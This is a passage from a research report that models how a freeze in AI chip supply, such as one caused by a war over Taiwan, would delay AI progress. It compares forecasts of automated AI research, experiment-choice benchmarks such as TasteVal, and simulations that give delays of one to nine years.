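Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Growth can accelerate even with σ below 1 because the bottleneck is work that only people can do, and AI keeps taking over more of that work. Automating more tasks would not shrink a shortage of experiment compute in the same way.

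The efficiency ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold, and the capability ratio is 3.45. Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of the trend to software. From software alone, the time horizon would double about every nine and a half months, which is still fast enough to meet the capability condition.

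When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 per cent, and only the capability condition failed in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of rates and in none with the slowest fifth.

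For a chip freeze, this theory's main weakness is that it leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its results apply to a laboratory that always has enough. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a shortage, but they have no good measurement of how much it would weaken the loop.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

A laboratory short of compute for experiments could still speed up its research by choosing its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments on eight new research problems, such as choosing training text and adapting pretrained models. The AI system being tested described each experiment in words, and a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 ran it on one H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

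They also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tackled each problem with the same coding agent and the same limit on chip time, and the best attempt served as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that an AI system reached in 20, the system's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4's was 0.03. The best systems' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

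These gains are mostly in reaching a good result sooner. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computation used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and this rate has not accelerated. In a freeze, a laboratory would want better methods than anyone has found, so this slower trend may be more relevant.

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and found no inventions in any. Most of the better ones combined published techniques. The human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for original work.

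Real research is also messier than these problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn stopped telling the systems how they would score the results, as happens when researchers have no agreed measure of success, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison was a little unfair to the model, because the human experts had worked with the scores. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was just noise, a check the best experts made at the start.

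Laboratories might replace some experiments with reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 reason for longer between experiments, and it began writing down predictions and rules for stopping failing runs. Its multiplier rose 1.38-fold, though the interval includes no gain, and the total cost of a run rose by 53 per cent. In a freeze, that would be a poor trade if the extra reasoning used chips that could have run experiments. A system that could reliably predict results would save more chip time. In predicting the results of 1,173 past experiments, the best systems have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90 per cent of it by late 2030.

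TasteVal assigns each system a problem, so it does not test whether AI can pick problems worth working on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests part of that skill with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

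### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models gave the ratings. The company has not published the ratings for individual categories, so outsiders cannot check the total.

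Tadepalli's theory roughly implies that if AI had fully automated 26 per cent of the work and laboratories could run unlimited AI researchers on it, the remaining human tasks would limit total research capacity to about 2.2 times its level without AI. At 60 per cent, the limit would be about ten times the level without AI. If the automated share keeps rising as fast as it did between February and August, the human bottleneck will soon matter much less, and the supply of chips will matter more.

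Other tests suggest that Anthropic's figure mainly covers the easier work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering AI systems, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But these decisions involve choosing between options, which is easier than inventing a method.

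In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to improve a model's training and compared their results with a recent human-invented method the agents had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

Epoch AI has also tested AI systems on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best systems scored 65 per cent on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six systems, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the systems tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important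 findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI's work differs from training models, but these faults would waste experiments in a laboratory that could not buy more chips.

### How long better choices could replace new chips

If Opus 5.5's advantage over the best human experts carried over to a whole laboratory, it would have the same effect as multiplying the laboratory's experiment compute by 2.3. The world's stock of chips, growing 2.6-fold a year, takes about ten months to grow that much, and OpenAI's, growing fourfold a year, takes seven. If the advantage were half as large in messier research, it would match less than two months of growth. Laboratories already use AI to help choose experiments, so part of the gain may have arrived before any freeze in chip supply began.

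The multiplier's growth rate matters more than its current level. If it doubled every three months, it would rise 16-fold in a year, far faster than any company's stock of chips grows. But AI systems improved at that rate while their developers were adding chips, and they would probably improve more slowly if the supply of new chips stopped.

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough correction. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025. Ivanov found that open models with the same pretraining loss gained 6.9 points a year. These figures imply that the multiplier would rise about 2.8-fold a year without better pretraining. That would be just enough to replace the growth in the world's chips, but not the growth at OpenAI. Uncertainty in the 4.6-point figure alone gives a range of 1.7-fold to 4.7-fold. At the rate before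 December 2025, one doubling for every 15.7 points, the multiplier would rise only 1.4-fold a year.

Improvement at 2.8-fold a year also could not last indefinitely. After three years, the best system would need about three-quarters of an hour of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. Most of those 40 hours were spent training models, and even a researcher who always chose correctly would have to run at least one experiment. If an expert's result took 30 experiments of equal size, perfect choices would cut the time needed by at most a factor of 30. Opus 5.5 has already achieved a factor of 2.3, and the remaining factor of 13 would make up for less than three years of lost growth in the world's chips, or less than two years at OpenAI. Learning more from smaller experiments would raise the limit.

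Better research judgement could also strengthen the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' condition and found that a fully automated laboratory would probably meet it. A laboratory that still spent a third of its research budget on people would fail the condition if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. When they put the same trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone kept accelerating progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call both results naive extrapolations, because each assumes that skill on single-chip problems grows as fast as skill in frontier research.

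Better choices of experiments therefore seem likely to make up for several months of missing experiment compute, and might make up for two or three years if the recent trend holds and carries over to large experiments. Even then, they would not make up for the larger training runs that new chips would have allowed.

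## What models predict for a freeze

Hiring more people, using AI systems as researchers and choosing experiments better could each make up for some of the missing computation. The overall speed of AI progress depends on all three, and on the larger training runs that new chips would have allowed. Several researchers have built models that combine these factors, and some have run them with the growth of computing power slowed or stopped. The resulting delays range from about one year to nine. Much of the difference comes from when the freeze begins and how much research AI systems can do by then.

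### Time horizon and computation

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a steady rate. Two equations link them:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1 − β)

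Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the horizon is some function F of effective compute alone. The second is Jones's research equation with experiment compute as the only input.

Suppose that 1 per cent more effective compute raises the horizon by s per cent. The horizon then grows at s times the combined growth rate of C and A. If experiment compute grows steadily for long enough, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute. If training and experiments also take constant shares of a laboratory's compute, then

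growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

When compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Both had grown at constant rates, so s must have been constant too, which makes F a power law.

The model assumes that no software intelligence explosion occurs. Its equations do not include labour, so in the model a million AI researchers would make discoveries no faster than a hundred would. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker warn that their forecast holds only while compute is the bottleneck and no such explosion has begun.

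They also sketch a version with human researchers, in which labour has two-thirds of the weight in research effort and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Because the formula is linear, ending compute growth would slow it by about 90 per cent in the long run, and the horizon would double about every six years instead of every seven months. Hiring makes little difference even with so much weight on labour, because extra staff can replace experiments but not larger training runs.

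### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the first equation is right and F is a power law, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models trained with the same methods. Lines for families trained with different methods should have the same slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

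After adjusting for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The line flattened among the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the bigger ones with too little text for their size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share explained to 95 per cent. The corrected slope s was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

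The test covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not consider it decisive, because it uses only two families and the line still bends a little. The test also bears only on the first equation. It does not check the claim that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, which is the claim a freeze strains most.

### Delays from OpenAI's spending plans

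The forecast concerns a slowdown in compute growth, not a halt. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reconstructed OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then extended it to 2030 using the company's own spending projections. On those projections, compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly.

AI systems would then reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. They would reach 80 per cent reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker let the slope decline as training compute grows, which fits their data slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven.

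The calendar dates are already outdated, because METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. Growth in compute may well slow even if Taiwan's factories keep running. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the time needed to build the next increase. Comparing a freeze with uninterrupted exponential growth therefore exaggerates how much the freeze would slow progress. Epoch AI adds that laboratories could keep expanding their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. In a freeze, they could do this only by taking chips from experiments or customers.

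### What the equations give for a complete halt

Applied to a halt, the proportional rule predicts that the time horizon stops growing altogether. That is correct only in the very long run. To see what happens in the first years, hold experiment compute constant in the second equation. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at rate g, the equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by A^(1 − β) shows that A^β rises by the same amount, βg, every year. Efficiency after t years is therefore

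A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

A threefold yearly gain corresponds to g = 1.1. The table shows efficiency after three years for that starting rate and two others. The lowest rate is the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han found in small models, and the highest is Ho's best guess for all training.

| Yearly gain before the halt | Three years on trend | Three years of halt, β = 1 | Three years of halt, β = 0.5 |
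|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 6.9× | 2.9× | 3.9× |
| 3× | 27× | 4.3× | 7× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 7.9× | 20× |

The starting rate of improvement makes much less difference in a halt than on trend. Projections from Ho's guess and from Patel and Han's measurement differ by a factor of 145 after three years on trend, but by only 2.7 in a halt with β at 1. When each gain makes further ideas harder to find, a field that has been improving quickly also uses up its easy ideas quickly.

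Progress slows but does not stop. If efficiency was tripling every year before the freeze and β is 1, it rises 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. The growth rate halves after 11 months, and the next halving takes another 22 months. If β is 0.5, both halvings take twice as long.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore such early years because the adjustment takes only months when experiment compute is growing quickly. If compute grows fourfold a year and λ is 1, half of any gap between the current and the long-run growth rate closes in about six months. The adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly, and it never finishes if compute stops growing. Ignoring the early years therefore works for the spending slowdown they studied but not for a freeze.

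In the same equations, the time horizon during a freeze rises only with efficiency, as A^0.45, because training compute is fixed. Three years of threefold gains that fade in this way would raise it 1.9-fold at β of 1 and 2.4-fold at β of 0.5, while the seven-month doubling trend would have raised it about 35-fold. An AI system that could complete one-day tasks at the start could complete tasks of about two days at the end, compared with seven working weeks under the trend. If a laboratory also made its largest training run four times longer, the system could complete tasks of about four days.

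The loss is so large because growth in training compute supplied about half of the historical trend, and that half disappears as soon as the largest runs stop growing. The calculation also holds research labour constant. Laboratories would keep hiring for a while, and AI systems would do more of the research, so it is closer to a lower bound on progress than to a forecast.

### The AI Futures Model

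The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes the labour that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leave out. It divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI systems take over coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon as effective compute grows, up to the level at which the forecasters guess an AI system could replace a laboratory's whole coding staff. In the second, AI systems improve their research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results, until they match the best human researcher. In the third, they improve themselves until they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly every mental task.

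In this model, extra coding labour can raise research effort at most about 15-fold, because experiments need chips. Better research taste has no such limit, because it gets more out of each experiment.

Users of the model can represent a freeze by stopping the growth of experiment and training compute on any date. The runs below use the parameter values of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters.

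| Growth of compute | Coding fully automated | From then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Ends at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Ends at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

If growth ends in 2027, the remaining three years of progress take twelve years, about four times as long. If it ends in 2029, the remaining 1.2 years of progress take 2.2 years, less than twice as long.

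A rough calculation reproduces the factor of four. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, and in the model these rates fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. The survey estimate is that ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, so growth in compute multiplies effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year. A hundredfold increase in labour raises effort only about threefold, so growth in labour multiplies effort by just 1.1 to 1.2 a year. Compute therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in effort.

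If that part disappears, software progress eventually slows to 30 per cent of the speed it would otherwise have had. The slowdown takes years, so software progress averages about half speed from 2027 to 2039. Training runs also stop growing, which removes the other source of progress, roughly half of the total. Overall progress therefore averages about a quarter of the speed it would have had without the freeze.

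The weakest step is the weight given to labour. If labour's exponent were 0.6, which is all the weight not given to compute, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply effort by 16 instead of three. Hiring would then account for just under half of the growth in effort, and the slowdown would be milder. The forecasters used a lower exponent because they think the quality of researchers matters much more than their number.

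### Why the start date matters

A later freeze leaves laboratories with far more chips. At the model's growth rates, they would have four to nine times as much experiment compute at the start of 2029 as at the start of 2027. They would also be much closer to automated coding, and their AI systems would already be doing more of the research.

Because progress slows gradually, a late freeze also delays a laboratory less. In the halt formula with β at 1, the first year still brings 2.1-fold progress instead of threefold, but the third brings only 1.3-fold. A laboratory that needs one more year of progress at the old pace is delayed only slightly, whereas one that needs three such years spends most of its time progressing at the slower later rates.

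How close AI systems are to automating coding and research matters more than the date a freeze begins. A freeze that began now would match the first run's date, but that run places full automation of coding three years away. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, which suggests that full automation of coding may be closer. If it is nearer to one year away, the 2029 run is the better guide, and the delay would be about one year instead of nine.

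Both runs keep the growth of compute at zero permanently, while a freeze of three to five years would end. If compute then resumed its old growth, each later level of computing power would arrive late by the length of the freeze, but with better algorithms than it would have had without one, so the delay to AI progress could hardly be longer than the freeze. For example, if progress ran at a quarter of normal speed during a four-year freeze starting in 2027, one of the three years of progress still needed to fully automate coding would be complete when the freeze ended. The other two would follow once chips returned, and coding would be fully automated around 2033, three years late. The delay would be longer if the rebuilt chip industry expanded more slowly than the old one.

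AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a newer set of runs from the summer of 2026, concerns regulation, but one of its policies resembles a severe cut in research compute. Once coding is fully automated, companies would have to use 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable, and the project counts another 5 per cent because some safety research would help with capabilities. Most of the delay comes just after the rule begins, at relatively low capability levels. Another rule, which would let companies use only AI models at least nine months old for research, would slow progress less at first and more later, when the newest AI systems would contribute most.

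### Losing chips instead of going without new ones

A variant of the AI Futures Model estimates that if a laboratory lost nine-tenths of its research compute, AI progress would be about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. This is relative to a laboratory whose compute and staff stay constant, so the sixfold slowdown is in addition to any slowdown from the freeze itself.

The variant differs from earlier models in how it treats new algorithms. The standard AI Futures Model, an older model by Davidson and Epoch AI's GATE all multiply the total training compute a laboratory has ever used by the efficiency of its current algorithms. A method that doubles efficiency then doubles the value of computation that finished years ago. In reality, a laboratory has to train with the new method to benefit from it. The variant therefore adds up effective compute as the laboratory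 uses it:

dX/dt = A × T

X is accumulated effective compute and T is the training compute used per year.

Having to repeat past training with a better algorithm makes little difference in a freeze. If a laboratory's training compute had been growing fourfold a year, it could repeat all the training it had ever done in about nine months at its current rate. After a tenfold cut in compute, the same work would take more than seven years.

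A cut laboratory also has to find better algorithms than the uncut one to reach the same capability, and those are harder to find. Let N be the slowdown. Once both laboratories have settled into steady progress, the cut one needs algorithms 10/N times as efficient at any given capability. If research effort falls by a factor of ρ, then N = ρ × (10/N)^β, and so

N = (ρ × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

The surveys imply that ρ is about 2.5 for a tenfold cut. The slowdown N is then 4 at β = 0.5, 5 at β = 1 and 6.3 at β = 2. It would be 2.5 if improvements never got harder to find, and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely fast.

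A fivefold cut in chips would make algorithmic progress 3.5 times slower once AI systems did all the research, according to a separate guess in the online discussion of export controls whose estimate for human researchers gave an exponent of 0.43. Extending this guess to a tenfold cut also gives a sixfold slowdown. The slowdown is larger than for human researchers because a laboratory that loses chips loses AI researchers as well as experiments.

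The timing of the cut hardly matters, unlike the timing of a freeze. In the simulations, the slowdown stays between about 5 and 6 whether the cut comes two years before automated coding or well after it, because both laboratories in the comparison have stopped growing. The main uncertainty is the current rate of software progress. The variant probably understates the harm, because it treats AI development as one continuous training run. Having a tenth of the chips would hurt a laboratory more if it had to start a new model from scratch.

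Chinese laboratories may provide a test. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses its overseas computing. With β at 1 and the survey exponent, the formula gives a twofold slowdown when a laboratory loses about 63 per cent of its compute.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After a three-year freeze, the world's stock of chips would be 8 to 18 times smaller than if it had kept growing 2- to 2.6-fold a year. By that estimate, fully automated research would run four to seven times more slowly than it would have without the freeze.

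Forethought sees this as a reason for governments to limit chips before software if they want to slow AI down. If they agree to pause software while the number of chips keeps growing, and the agreement later collapses, the explosion that follows could be 25 times faster within a few years, whereas a freeze on chips avoids that build-up.

### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

Earlier forecasts of a war's effect on AI mostly covered only the supply of chips, and they disagreed widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other manufacturers would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and contrasts it with a discussion in which world production of microprocessors fell to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Neither figure is a direct estimate of the delay to AI, since laboratories would keep their chips and their researchers would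 keep working. At the time, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The post criticised AI forecasters for ignoring the possibility of an invasion and called for proper modelling.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* comes closest to supplying it. It takes a forecast of American and Chinese compute, subtracts what an attack would destroy, and uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate how much later each country would reach superintelligence. The attacks target data centres, chip factories or both.

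Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of today's compute does little to delay superintelligence, because growing production soon replaces what was lost. An attack on the chip supply chain alone is almost exactly a chip freeze. It probably removes more than 90 per cent of new compute for years, and it causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The delay is longest when the attack comes early in AI development and shrinks as laboratories install the chips they need, as in the runs that end growth in 2027 and 2029. Across all the attacks, the delay is roughly one to five years, and no attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three.

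A government could recover part of the loss by taking over the surviving compute. In the simulation, the leading laboratory gets 90 per cent of its country's chips and stops serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of combined attacks on data centres and factories. If the attack hits only the supply chain, the laboratory could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

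That gain would happen only once. If the United States holds 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and OpenAI received nine-tenths of it, the company's capacity would rise about sixfold from its share at the end of 2025. Ending its service to customers would roughly double its research compute again. Together, these steps would add as much compute as about 21 months of OpenAI's former growth. They would largely offset a short freeze but leave a shortfall in one that lasted four or five years. The simulation also assumes that governments and investors would pay to keep building data centres during a war, when many would prefer to wait.

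Guesses made without a model are even further apart. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithmic research continued. Another online guess is that ending all processor production would make the wait only 1.3 to 3 times as long, because enough chips already exist. The first guess is about lasting restrictions, so it is a poor guide to a freeze that ends after a few years.

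### The models compared

| Model | What drives algorithmic progress | AI labour | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, long-run rule | Experiment compute | None | Time horizon stops growing |
| The same equations in the first three years | Experiment compute | None | Efficiency rises 4.3–7×, instead of 27× |
| AI Futures Model, growth ends in 2027 | Experiment compute, human and AI labour, research taste | Takes over coding, then the choice of experiments | About 4 times slower |
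| AI Futures Model, growth ends in 2029 | As above | As above | Less than 2 times slower |
| AI Futures Model, adapted for a tenfold cut | As above, but new algorithms help only later training | As above | About 6 times slower than a freeze |
| *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* | The AI Futures Project's software model | As above | Delay of about 1 to 5 years |
| Davidson and Houlden's simulation | AI labour, with experiment compute constant | Does all the research from the start | Faster progress: a 60 per cent chance of three years' progress in one |

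Davidson and Houlden reach the opposite result from the others mainly because their simulation starts with research already fully automated, while the freeze in the AI Futures runs comes before automation. Once research is automated, progress would slow substantially only if ideas quickly became harder to find or experiments became a hard limit, and both remain possible.

The agreement among the middle rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures runs, the tenfold cut and the simulation of attacks all use the same model of software progress. That model's estimate of how progress depends on experiment compute comes from surveys and interviews with a small group of researchers. If those researchers overestimate how well they could work with fewer chips, all of these results understate the slowdown.

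The models also apply the same algorithmic efficiency multiplier to training runs of every size. The MIT experiments suggest that much of the past gain grew with the size of the run. If so, part of the progress attributed to research in the models would end when training runs stop growing, and progress in the first years of a freeze would be slower than in any of the AI Futures runs. As a rough comparison, starting the halt formula at 1.9-fold yearly gains instead of threefold would put efficiency after three years at 2.9 to 3.9 times its starting level instead of 4.3 to 7 times.
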